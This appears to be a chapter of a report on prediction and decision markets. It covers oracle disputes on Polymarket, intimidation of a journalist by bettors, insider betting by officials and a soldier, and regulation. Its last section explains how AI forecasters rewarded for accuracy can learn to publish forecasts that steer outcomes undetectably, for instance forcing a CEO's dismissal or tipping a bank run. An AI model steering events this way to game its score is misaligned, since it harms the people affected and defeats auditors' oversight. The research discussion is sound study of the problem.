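Waiting a day would have prevented the false ruling, because the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) removed the edit before its next round of updates. ISW now posts a note on the map while staff are making changes and another when the day's version is final. A contract can easily require the final version, although an employee who can alter that version could still cheat.

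### A war correspondent with 90 minutes to change a story

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. He did not know that Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if the debris landed in Israel, so the contract's outcome depended on whether the explosion came from a warhead or from debris.

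Strangers began asking Fabian to correct the report. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes how the requests became threats. A man calling himself Haim said he and others stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. He mentioned Fabian's family and neighbourhood, and later gave him 90 minutes to change the story. Another bettor offered a journalist who knew Fabian a share of the winnings for persuading him to change the story.

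Someone also circulated a fake screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. If enough people had believed it, the bettors might not have needed him to change anything.

Fabian stood by his report, which he based on footage of the blast and information from the military and rescue services. He went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. But he admits in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) that he was tempted to give in because the detail hardly mattered. Journalists check a report more carefully the more it matters to readers, and they may have little reason to defend a minor detail, even when strangers have bet large sums on it.

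The contract's default gave people who had bet on "no" more reason to pressure him. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, they would win, so they only had to get the confirmation removed and didn't have to prove an interception.

About $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, according to the Inquirer article. Bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute, and one of them stood to win $1.6 million if the market resolved to "yes". Hardly anyone was likely to learn more about the explosion by then, so the new bets were mainly about how the anonymous people who settle Polymarket's disputes would vote.

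### How a disputed answer reaches a vote

Those voters hold the token of UMA, a blockchain project that provides the oracle for many of Polymarket's markets. Most questions never reach them. The procedure assumes that a proposed answer is right unless somebody pays to challenge it, and usually works as follows:

1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "yes", and puts up a bond of about $750.
2. Other people have about two hours to dispute it by putting up a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer is final and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
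3. After a first dispute, Polymarket's software asks for a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to UMA's token holders.
4. Holders who have locked up their tokens vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Each token counts as one vote.
5. The winning answer settles the bets. The side that put up a bond for the wrong answer loses it, and part of the money goes to the other side. Voters who chose the winning answer earn rewards, while those who chose another lose a small part of their tokens.

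The bond deters careless proposals but is small compared with many bets. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that should be worthless and proposes the false answer that would make them pay $1 each. The trader gains $10,000 if nobody objects and loses $750 if somebody does, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance that nobody objects is above 7%. In a busy market that chance is almost zero, because the losing side is watching. In August 2025 UMA restricted proposals on Polymarket's questions to people on an approved list, which should reduce such attempts but does not change the final vote.

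Nobody can pay UMA's voters for being right, because their vote determines the official answer. UMA can only pay them for agreeing with the majority, so voters earn more by voting the way they expect the others to vote, even if that means voting for a false "yes". The vote can therefore settle on either the true answer or a false one, depending on what everyone expects, just as the bank shares had two consistent prices.

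Secret voting makes it harder for voters to copy each other, but they can still discuss the question beforehand and hold the contracts that the vote will settle.

### Attack or negligence in the minerals market

In early 2025 Donald Trump wanted a deal giving the United States a share of Ukraine's mineral income. Polymarket users traded about $7 million in a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to such a deal before April. The contract had been trading at around 10 cents before UMA's voters ruled "yes" in late March. The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

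Some traders called this an attack, saying that one large holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes, to rescue a losing bet. If that count is right, voters cast about 20 million tokens in total. The holder could not have forced the result alone, because a majority would have required more than 5 million of the other 15 million votes. But if the other votes had split evenly, the holder's share would have turned a tie into a 62.5% majority.

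Others blamed negligence. On this account, the large voters were the same people who vote in most of UMA's disputes, and had no bets on Ukraine. They did not study the question properly and chose the answer they expected to win, because they would have lost tokens by voting with the minority. Ukraine had accepted draft terms in February before a quarrel at the White House prevented the signing, so a hurried voter might have thought "yes" was defensible.

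Proof that the large voters also held "yes" contracts would support the corruption explanation. The size of their votes does not support it, because a careless voter can own as many tokens as a corrupt one. Hidden holdings are also hard to rule out when one person can use several accounts. Negligence is at least as plausible, since it explains why so many other voters agreed. But negligence is hardly more reassuring, because punishing conspirators would not fix a system that rewards people for following the crowd.

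Polymarket said that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds on the grounds that the market had not failed. The traders who lost money had therefore understood both the negotiations and Polymarket's guidance correctly.

### UFO files and the power to define a word

The minerals ruling is hard to defend on the facts. A dispute in December 2025 depended more on what would count as proof. Polymarket had a contract, with about $16 million in trading, on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files that year. The contract resolved to "yes", and critics objected that the government had released no such files.

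"Declassify" can mean ordering officials to lift the secrecy, actually lifting it, or publishing the files. A government may also publish old material that was never secret, or release a document with most of the text blacked out. Traders can agree on what the government did and still disagree about who won. A better contract would say which agency must publish what, and where, but traders may then be betting on a technicality instead of the event that interested them.

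No contract's wording covers every case, so somebody has to interpret it, and the operator has a lot of power even when others cast the final vote. Polymarket writes the question, names the source used to settle it and can publish a clarification after trading has begun. Suppose a contract on whether two countries will "agree" to a deal trades at 60 cents because their leaders have shaken hands. If the operator then announces that only signatures count, the price might fall to 5 cents. Anyone who knew about the announcement in advance could make 55 cents per contract by selling before it.

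The operator can also replace a source, as Polymarket did with the Paris sensor. That was sensible for new bets, but changing the source for bets already under way would be more dangerous, because two stations can differ by a degree and the operator would know which traders the switch would help.

In March 2026, Kalshi refused to pay out on bets that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power, citing a policy against bets on a person's death, according to the Inquirer article. Customers could therefore predict the event correctly and still lose because of how it happened. Unlike UMA's anonymous voters, Kalshi is a regulated company that its customers can complain about or sue.

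### What better rulings cost

Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose a cheat has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source. If two out of three must agree, and the chances are independent, the chance of a false ruling falls to 2.8%. It stays at 10% if the second and third sources copy the first. Copying is common in news. One of the people pressing Fabian complained that an Indian business site was already repeating the reporter's account of the strike, so a contract that required three news reports might still have depended on one reporter.

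Checks for tampering work best when they compare a record with something the cheater didn't control. The Paris spike looked suspicious because nearby stations had not recorded it and because humidity fell at the same time. Such checks take time and expertise, and a real local event can look like a fault. An operator allowed to reject strange readings also gains some freedom to choose the winner, unless it sets the criteria for rejection in advance.

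A named arbiter, such as a retired judge, can hear both sides, give reasons and face consequences for a corrupt decision. But a named arbiter is also easy to find. Gamblers took only a few days to contact Fabian and threaten his family, even though he had never agreed to settle anybody's bet. Three arbiters would be harder to bribe or intimidate than one, but the operator would have to pay and protect them all, which makes little sense for a $10,000 market.

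Barring people from voting on markets in which they hold a position would remove the most obvious motive for a false vote. To enforce this, the operator has to know who owns each account, and people who want anonymous markets will object. A voter could still bet through a friend. The rule also would not have prevented the minerals ruling if the voters were merely careless. Preventing careless rulings would require paying voters for careful work, perhaps with an appeal to experts who can penalise a majority that ruled wrongly.

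Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) that large stakes on one report give people a reason to corrupt it. A limit on the total bet would keep the prize below the cost of corrupting the source. It would have helped Fabian, since most of the money arrived after the dispute began. Stopping trade as soon as somebody disputed the answer would have had much the same effect, but traders couldn't have sold their contracts while they waited for a ruling.

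### When a policy depends on the record

Limiting the bets helps much less when the record also determines a policy, because people can then profit from a false record without betting. Suppose 20 million UMA tokens vote and each costs $1. Someone could buy just over half of them for about $10 million, cast a false vote and sell them again. If the scandal cut the token's price by 20%, this would cost about $2 million, plus whatever the buying itself added to the price. Few traders in a market with $7 million in trading volume could win enough to justify that, since volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. But a company that would gain $50 million from a government decision could easily justify it.

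Excluding voters who hold contracts isn't enough here either. A voter with no bet may still work for the company, live beside the proposed road or belong to the party that supports it.

Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the Paris sensor's readings for take-offs and landings, Insurance Journal reports, so a false one could put passengers in danger. Some insurance policies pay automatically when a weather reading crosses a set level, without requiring proof of loss. A business with such a policy could gain far more from a false reading than the $21,398 won on Polymarket, so insurers pay firms like Hallali's to certify the data. He says he spotted the April spikes so quickly because of this work. A government that used a reading to trigger disaster relief would need similar checks.

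In a decision market, the expectation of tampering can change which policy a government adopts. Suppose policy A would bring a region's welfare score to 50 points and policy B would bring it to 52. Traders know this but also think that if A wins, there is a 10% chance that its supporters will get the official score raised by 30 points. A contract that pays according to the official score is then worth 53 points under A and 52 under B, so the government adopts A. No one has manipulated the price, and honest traders can't profit by trading against it, because 53 is an accurate forecast of what the contract will pay.

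MetaDAO avoids this problem by paying its traders in tokens, which suits an organisation whose goal is a higher token price. A government that cares about health or pollution has to measure them, and the officials who do so may work for the people whose policy is being evaluated. An independent statistics office would help, as would choosing the measure before anyone proposes a policy.

A wrong ruling is also harder to undo once a government has acted on it. A betting site can refund its customers (Polymarket chose not to), but a government can't easily take back a bank rescue or reopen a hospital after the staff have left. It could wait until the time for appeals has passed, but a failing bank may not survive that long. Keeping the status quo until a dispute is over also gives opponents of a change a reason to start one, much as the 48-hour rule gave gamblers a reason to silence Fabian.

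## Bets by people who control the outcome

People who can change an event can win a bet on it without falsifying the record. A minister who has bet that the government will approve a bridge, for example, can win by approving it. Most known cases come from betting sites whose prices don't trigger policy. But a decision market needs traders who know a lot about the options, and many of them will also have some control over the outcome.

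### Knowing a decision, changing it and timing it

Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the minister approves the bridge by 30 June. The minister buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and will gain $40,000 if they pay out. If the minister had already decided to approve, other traders lose money but the public gets the same bridge. If the minister would otherwise have refused, the bet has changed the decision. A minister who had planned to approve in July, after a safety review, might skip the review to meet the deadline. Or the minister might announce approval "in principle" because the contract's wording counts that as approval.

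Trading on a decision that has already been made is unfair to other traders, but it corrupts the decision itself only if someone changes, times or frames the decision to win the bet. The two are hard to keep separate when a minister knows beforehand that she will be able to bet after deciding, because she then has a reason to choose the outcome traders think is less likely. If traders think approval is 90% likely, a winning $10,000 bet on approval would gain about $1,100, while the same bet on refusal would gain $90,000.

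An event that people bet on can be very easy to change. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by saying he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", so anyone who had bet on those words won. He apparently did this for fun, because it was easy. There is no sign that he had money on the words, and they affected no business decision.

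Bets with narrow deadlines give people who control an event more reason to adjust its timing, because a winning bet pays more. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A "yes" contract for an attack on a particular day cost 10 cents on average, while one covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 on the single day and about $1,300 on the longer period.

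### Two engineers who can make a forecast come true

In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), Chakraborty and Das modelled traders who help determine the result, and they extended the analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016). In their model, Alice and Bob can trade, and then each takes an action that decides half of the outcome.

Suppose Alice and Bob are engineers, each building half of a product. The market forecasts what share of the two halves will be ready on time and opens at 50%. It pays each trader $400 times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the forecast. Alice trades first. Bob may or may not trade after her, and behaves honestly if he doesn't.

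Alice thinks Bob's half will probably be late. If she expects him to trade, she lowers the forecast to 25% and delivers her half late, even if it is ready. Bob then earns the most by lowering the forecast to zero and delivering late too, even if his half is ready. Alice earns $75, Bob earns $25, and the company gets nothing on time. The final forecast is exactly right, so nobody could detect the problem from the market's record of accuracy.

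Alice and Bob don't need to meet or make a deal. Alice stops at 25% because that leaves Bob just enough profit to deliver late. If she lowered the forecast to 10%, he would earn only $4 by delivering late. He could instead deliver on time, making the true share 50%, and earn $64 at her expense by correcting the forecast. The 25% figure comes from the payment formula, so readers can learn very little from it about what Alice knows.

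If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice can't count on an accomplice and has to predict what he will honestly do. Suppose she is certain that he won't trade and 75% sure that his half will be late. She then forecasts that 12.5% of the work will be on time. This is the true expected share, partly because she has decided to deliver her own half late on purpose.

Doubt about who is trading can therefore make prices more informative, whereas in the vaccine example of Chen, Gao and colleagues, doubt about who had a stake made them less informative. However, the doubt must be large. With this payment formula and Alice 75% sure about Bob, Chakraborty and Das find that she forecasts honestly only if the chance that Bob stays out of the market is above about 95%. In the cases they plot for three common formulas, this threshold is between about 80% and 100%.

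The model is designed to be close to a worst case. Alice and Bob each control half of the result, and neither has a salary, a reputation or a boss. A modest bonus for finishing on time could outweigh the $75. The problem almost disappears in a large election, where no voter has much influence. But many government decisions depend on a few people, and the bets can be much larger than $75.

### What successful long shots suggest

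The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for signs of inside knowledge in all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a long shot as purchases of at least $2,500 by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. About 14% of the 66,425 long shots won, compared with 25% of those in political markets.

The gap between 14% and 25% is weak evidence of inside knowledge. A bet at 5 cents should win about 5% of the time and one at 35 cents about 35%, so political long shots might win more often because they cost more. The brief doesn't compare each bet's success with its own price. Long shots on elections won 23.5% of the time, although hardly anyone has inside knowledge of how millions of people will vote. The Collective attributes some of that success to markets underestimating Donald Trump in 2024.

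Long-shot bets on decisions by governments, armies, central banks and similar groups, where the Collective considers the risk from insiders highest, won 27.6% of the time. If they had won only as often as long shots on elections, the success rate for all political long shots would still have been about 23%.

The results for military markets are harder to explain away. Long shots in these markets won 51.8% of the time, but correctly priced bets at 35 cents or less should win at most 35% of the time in the long run, whatever the mix of prices. Winning long shots also outnumbered losing ones in most of the 12 hours before these markets closed. This is what we would expect if some traders knew when an attack was coming.

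Even so, the bets are not independent. Before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, eight accounts placed 19 winning long shots worth $164,292 and made $1.8 million. All 19 depended on the same strike, so they are closer to one surprising result than to 19. Some traders also use software to spot suspicious bets and copy them, so one insider can produce several winning accounts. Israel had already been attacking Iran, so a lucky guess was also possible.

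None of this shows that anyone changed a decision. A general who bets on an attack date he already knows and one who chooses the date to win a bet would leave the same trading record. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know what the general would have done without the bet, perhaps from earlier plans or messages.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers outcomes that depend on a single person, such as a politician's choice of words, easier to manipulate, though fewer people know them in advance. Long shots in markets on such outcomes won only 14.7% of the time. This is indirect evidence against widespread cheating by the people who control the outcomes, since such cheating should have produced a higher figure. But there were only 422 of these bets, and a few cheats could be hidden among many losing gamblers.

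### A soldier who bet on his own mission

In April 2026 US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army special forces soldier, over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he was involved in planning the operation from about 8 December 2025. He opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December and placed around 13 bets totalling $33,034, including bets that Maduro would be "out" by 31 January and that US forces would be in Venezuela by then. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881. Three days later, prosecutors say, he asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

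Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says the bets broke no laws. The court chose a jury on 7 December 2026, and opening statements were due the next day (Fisher 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*).

The charges concern what the master sergeant knew, and prosecutors don't allege that he altered the operation. Someone of his rank could hardly have ordered the raid, but he took part in it, so he might have had some influence over whether it succeeded. If the allegations are true, he had about $400,000 that depended on what happened before the end of January. That would have given him a reason to play down a problem that called for a delay, whether or not he acted on it.

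His bets could have done harm even if they influenced nobody on the American side. Buying pushes up the price, which the other side can see, so a market that helps forecasters by uncovering secret plans also endangers the soldiers carrying them out. In the Iranian case, prices rose sharply hours before the strike.

### Would attackers bet on their attacks?

In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a project of its research agency, DARPA, over fears that people would cause harm to win bets. The market would have let traders forecast political and military developments in the Middle East. Hanson, who helped design it, was interested in questions such as whether moving US troops would make a war more or less likely. In July two senators complained that terrorists could profit from their own attacks, and the cancellation came the next day. The press nicknamed the project "terrorism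 futures".

Hanson replied that the planned stakes were only tens of dollars, far too little to pay for an attack. Terrorists who wanted to profit could already bet much more against airline shares. If they did trade in the Policy Analysis Market, their bets would raise the price and warn the authorities.

The point about small stakes is convincing for the market he designed, but not for today's markets. Polymarket's military markets had attracted $1.9 billion in trading by March 2026.

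The comparison with shares has some support. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found no evidence that anyone with advance knowledge had profited by trading securities, although the attacks made airline shares plunge. People who are willing to die for a cause may not care about trading profits. But a share price hardly reacts to the murder of one official or a small bomb, whereas a contract can pay out on exactly that event and could therefore attract an ordinary criminal.

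The warning might also come too late, because attackers have good reason to bet at the last minute, when less can go wrong with their plans. The authorities would have to distinguish these bets from those of ordinary gamblers, and an attacker could bet on false targets to divert the police. Hanson's argument is strongest for a small market where the authorities watch closely and know who every trader is.

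### When inside knowledge is worth having

Decision markets need informed traders. As the coin examples showed, letting insiders trade before a decision also reduces decision selection bias. But insiders may be able to change the outcome they are betting on.

A market on the bridge's cost is much more useful for making a decision than a market on whether the bridge will get approval. Engineers who trade on the cost may reveal problems that their managers would prefer to hide, whereas a minister who trades on approval reveals something the minister could have announced. But the engineers can also make the bridge more expensive, and they have a reason to do so if they can profit from bad news.

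Other traders may stop doing their own research if they think the people in charge are betting. Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, argues that small traders then study the powerful instead of the facts. He gives the example of Federal Reserve officials betting on interest rates. The programs that copy suspected insiders on Polymarket fit his description. Copying makes prices more accurate about what officials will do, but it adds no information about which decisions would be best.

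### Bans on people and bans on contracts

Banning decision-makers from betting on their own decisions loses little information, because they can speak publicly instead. But such a ban is hard to enforce. In April 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective noted that Polymarket's users traded without verified identities and could each run several accounts. Polymarket had not banned trading by people who can influence an outcome until March 2026. The Collective therefore prefers to ban or restrict whole categories of contract, particularly those on decisions by small groups. This would remove both the temptation and the forecasts, including interest-rate forecasts that Federal Reserve researchers consider valuable. Some of the betting would probably move to sites beyond the regulator's reach.

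US law deals better with officials who misuse secret information than with those who change a decision to win a bet. Since 2010 it has barred federal employees from using non-public government information to trade futures or swaps, a broad class of financial contracts. Van Dyke's trial may depend partly on whether his bets were swaps. According to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026), prosecutors argue that they were because contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic". Appeals courts disagree about how far federal law covers prediction markets. Outside government, commodity law has traditionally let companies trade on what they know about their own business. Haque's *Don't mention the rules* (2026) argues that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must redefine insider trading before it can police prediction markets well.

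On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that the rule does not ban these contracts automatically, although Fisher describes it as a prohibition. The agency first decides whether one of these activities determines the payout and, if so, whether the contract is against the public interest. A contract on a military raid could fail this test, but the agency would not consider the public interest for a contract on the minister's bridge, because none of the listed activities determines its payout.

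Congress was still considering bills to bar certain people from betting. One would stop officials and congressional staff from betting on government action while they hold non-public information, and a prosecutor would have to prove that they held it. *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets* (Revell, 2026) describes another, aimed at bets on policy and elections. *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that two House Democrats announced a broader bill in early December, covering the president, Congress and Supreme Court justices. A flat ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what the official knew.

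### Disclosure and position limits

Hanson concludes in his slides that making a group's net trades visible is better than banning the group. Disclosure, like OldTek's rule that the chief executive must trade under their own name, helps against people who want to push a price. He leaves moral hazard, the temptation to change the event itself, for another talk.

Disclosure can even make that problem worse. If traders learn that the minister holds 50,000 approval contracts, they will expect approval and bid up the price. The minister could then sell at a profit and refuse the bridge. Requiring officials to hold their contracts until the market settles would prevent this, but would leave them with a reason to approve. Disclosure does make it possible to catch officials who bet on their own decisions. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), a new CFTC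 reporting regime will apply to event contracts from 29 January 2027, under a rule that makes exchanges collect traders' identities. Regulators could use such records even if the public never sees them.

Position limits reduce the incentive to manipulate an outcome only if they cap the possible winnings and not just the stake. Van Dyke allegedly made more than 12 times what he bet, so a $3,500 cap on stakes, like PredictIt's in 2025, would still have let him make about $43,000 at the same odds. A cap of 3,500 contracts, each paying $1, would have kept his profit below $3,500. That is probably too little for a minister to risk a career over, but it might be enough to persuade an engineer to deliver a week late.

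An organisation running its own decision market can also restrict the staff who carry out a project to betting on its success. Companies do something similar when they pay managers in shares and forbid them to bet against the company. The bridge's engineers would then gain nothing by sabotaging it. But they also couldn't profit from revealing that it was going badly, which is often what the organisation most needs to hear from them. It could reward engineers directly for reporting problems that they didn't cause and that independent inspectors confirm.

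## AI forecasters whose predictions change what happens

Alice and Bob, the engineers who profited from delivering late, changed the outcome by what they did at work. A forecasting system may be able to change an outcome just by publishing a forecast, if people act on it. If the system is rewarded only for accuracy in training, it can learn to publish forecasts that make events easier to predict, without having any goal for how those events turn out.

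Suppose a shop orders as many loaves each day as its software expects to sell, and customers want between 80 and 120. A forecast of 100 is too high on slow days, but a forecast of 80 is always right because the shop orders 80 loaves and sells them all. Software trained to match the sales figures therefore does best by forecasting 80 or fewer. Its record will look perfect because the sales figures leave out customers who went home without bread.

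Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning. It gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If the bank's model puts the risk at 10% and the higher payments raise it to 15%, the model's estimate is too low because the bank acted on it.

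### Bots level with professional forecasters

People now have good reason to act on AI forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points, so it matters a lot which bots people consult.

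Other comparisons give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI models with people who have excellent forecasting records. The institute published its conclusion in a July post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

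These contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a decision market needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each option. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the abilities that researchers still need to test. A bot's entry in a tournament is also unlikely to influence an election or a war, so the results don't show how the same systems would behave if a government acted on their forecasts.

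### When a wrong forecast scores better

Suppose a system forecasts an event with probability p, and its readers' reactions then make the true chance f(p). Under the quadratic rule, the average loss (the squared gap between forecast and result) is

f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p²

which equals

f(p) × (1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The first part of the second line measures how uncertain the event is, and the last part measures the forecast's error. A forecast that affects the event can therefore lower the loss by making the event more certain as well as by being correct.

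The charity appeal that attracts more donors when people expect it to succeed had the response function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. Now suppose depositors watch the forecast of a bank run closely, so the chance of a run responds more strongly, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Case | Forecast | True chance | Uncertainty | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 1/3 (self-consistent) | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
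| Charity appeal | 0 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Bank run | 0.5 (self-consistent) | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bank run | 0 | 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Bank run | 1 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

For the charity, a forecast of zero scores best. That forecast is false, because the appeal still has a 20% chance, and harmful, because the correct forecast would have raised the chance to 33%. For the bank, the correct forecast has the highest loss. Forecasting either a certain run or no run cuts the loss to 0.10, so the system gains by pushing the event toward either extreme.

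When a forecast triggers a decision, an AI can get a better score by steering that decision, even if all its forecasts are correct. Suppose OldTek's board will dismiss the chief executive if an AI puts the chance of meeting the earnings target below 50%. The company has a 60% chance of meeting the target if the chief executive stays and a 10% chance if the board dismisses them. A forecast of 60% keeps the chief executive in place and is correct, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 10% causes the dismissal and is also correct, with an expected squared error of 0.09. A system trained only for accuracy would therefore forecast 10%, and an auditor who checked its record would find nothing wrong.

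Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Developers train large language models with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes false certainty very heavily. In the charity example, the highest-scoring forecast under that rule is about 18%, which makes the true chance about 27%. This forecast is less extreme than zero, but it is still too low and reduces the charity's donations.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases of this kind, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how readers react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts at the extremes. The possible error grows with the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, it is at most the slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from one half.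 For the charity, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which is exactly the zero forecast's error. The researchers also simulated events with five possible outcomes and random linear reactions, where errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can keep the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly readers react to the forecast. But the reward for accuracy under this rule varies enormously with the probability of the event. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and an AI trained this way might learn little about events with even odds. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

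The rule also gives some self-consistent forecasts better scores than others. In the newspaper example where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a bank run would each be correct, the highest probability of "yes" scores best. The wording of the question could therefore decide whether the bank survives. A system would forecast a 90% chance of a run if asked whether the bank will suffer one, but a 90% chance of no run if asked whether the bank will avoid one.

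### Retraining on the results

Developers usually retrain an outdated model on newer data. Each new version fits results that it can no longer change, so retraining doesn't reward steering outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent model if people react mildly enough to changes in the forecasts and the loss function is well behaved, but without those conditions it may never settle.

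Suppose a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 20% then makes the chance 80%. Retraining the model raises its forecast to 80%, which lowers the chance to 20%, and the forecasts alternate between the two figures forever. Moving the forecast only halfway from 20% to 80% would bring it to 50%, which is correct because it makes the chance of a jam 50%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a research review, describes a similar method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

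Retraining can also settle on the forecast with the highest loss. In the bank example with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, a first forecast of 90% leads to 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually 50%, where the loss is highest. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods that look for stable forecasts can fail this way, and argues for reducing the loss directly, including the part that comes from the forecast's influence. That is reasonable if the operator would be happy with the more predictable world. But for the bank's depositors, it would mean training a system to make a run either very likely or very unlikely, depending on which it found first.

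When there are several self-consistent forecasts, the first version of the forecaster determines which one retraining reaches. In the newspaper example, the forecast rises to a 90% chance of a run if the first version predicts 70%, and falls to 10% if it predicts 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety benefit in this, because the system isn't choosing the outcome to serve a goal. But someone has to choose the first version, and an operator who understood the process could choose one that leads to the outcome they want.

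### Steering without a plan

A system could steer outcomes deliberately if it had some model of how its readers react. It would search the possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. But selection can produce the same behaviour in systems that do no planning.

Suppose a company tries two versions of a forecaster in the bank example, each in a different city. One always says 50% and has an average loss of 0.25. The other always says 90% because of a quirk in its training. That forecast makes the true chance 82%, so its average loss is 0.154. Neither version has any information that people read its forecasts. The company uses the second version everywhere because of its lower loss, and thinks it has chosen the better forecaster.

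Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the highest-rated post in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* collection, made this worry well known. The story is about a forecasting machine that is built only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world in ways its makers did not intend. Readers disagreed about whether ordinary training would lead to this by default.

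Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments on a version of that question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, a learner had to predict two numbers that varied around zero. If its forecast for one of them was above 0.5, the other stopped varying in the next round. A false forecast above 0.5 therefore reduced accuracy somewhat in the current round but made the next round easier to predict.

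Learners gave honest forecasts near zero under ordinary training, but often gave the false forecast under population-based training, especially in large populations. Krueger and colleagues kept the same measure of success and only added a process that selected learners by their results, which included the benefits of earlier false forecasts.

This behavior can also arise without selection between learners. In another test, cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated. In three of five runs, learners trained with Q-learning, a common method, still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time without any selection. The learner usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the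 point from having cooperated before. It credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned. An AI that publishes similar forecasts day after day could make the same mistake and learn to steer outcomes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommender predicts which articles people will click. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove away some types of reader faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained normally. The simulated readers were designed to change in response to what they were shown, so any recommender would have shifted their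 interests somewhat. The experiment therefore shows only that selection made the effect larger.

The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's false forecast would make the next round easier for a rival. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

These toy settings use tiny learners and invented readers. Hudson's experiments with neural networks were also artificial, and they rewarded steering from the start. Neither Hudson nor Krueger and colleagues tested a language model that forecasts real events. Their results show that steering can emerge from a reward for accuracy, but not how often it would in the AI forecasters people now consult.

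### Scoring the forecasts that nobody reads

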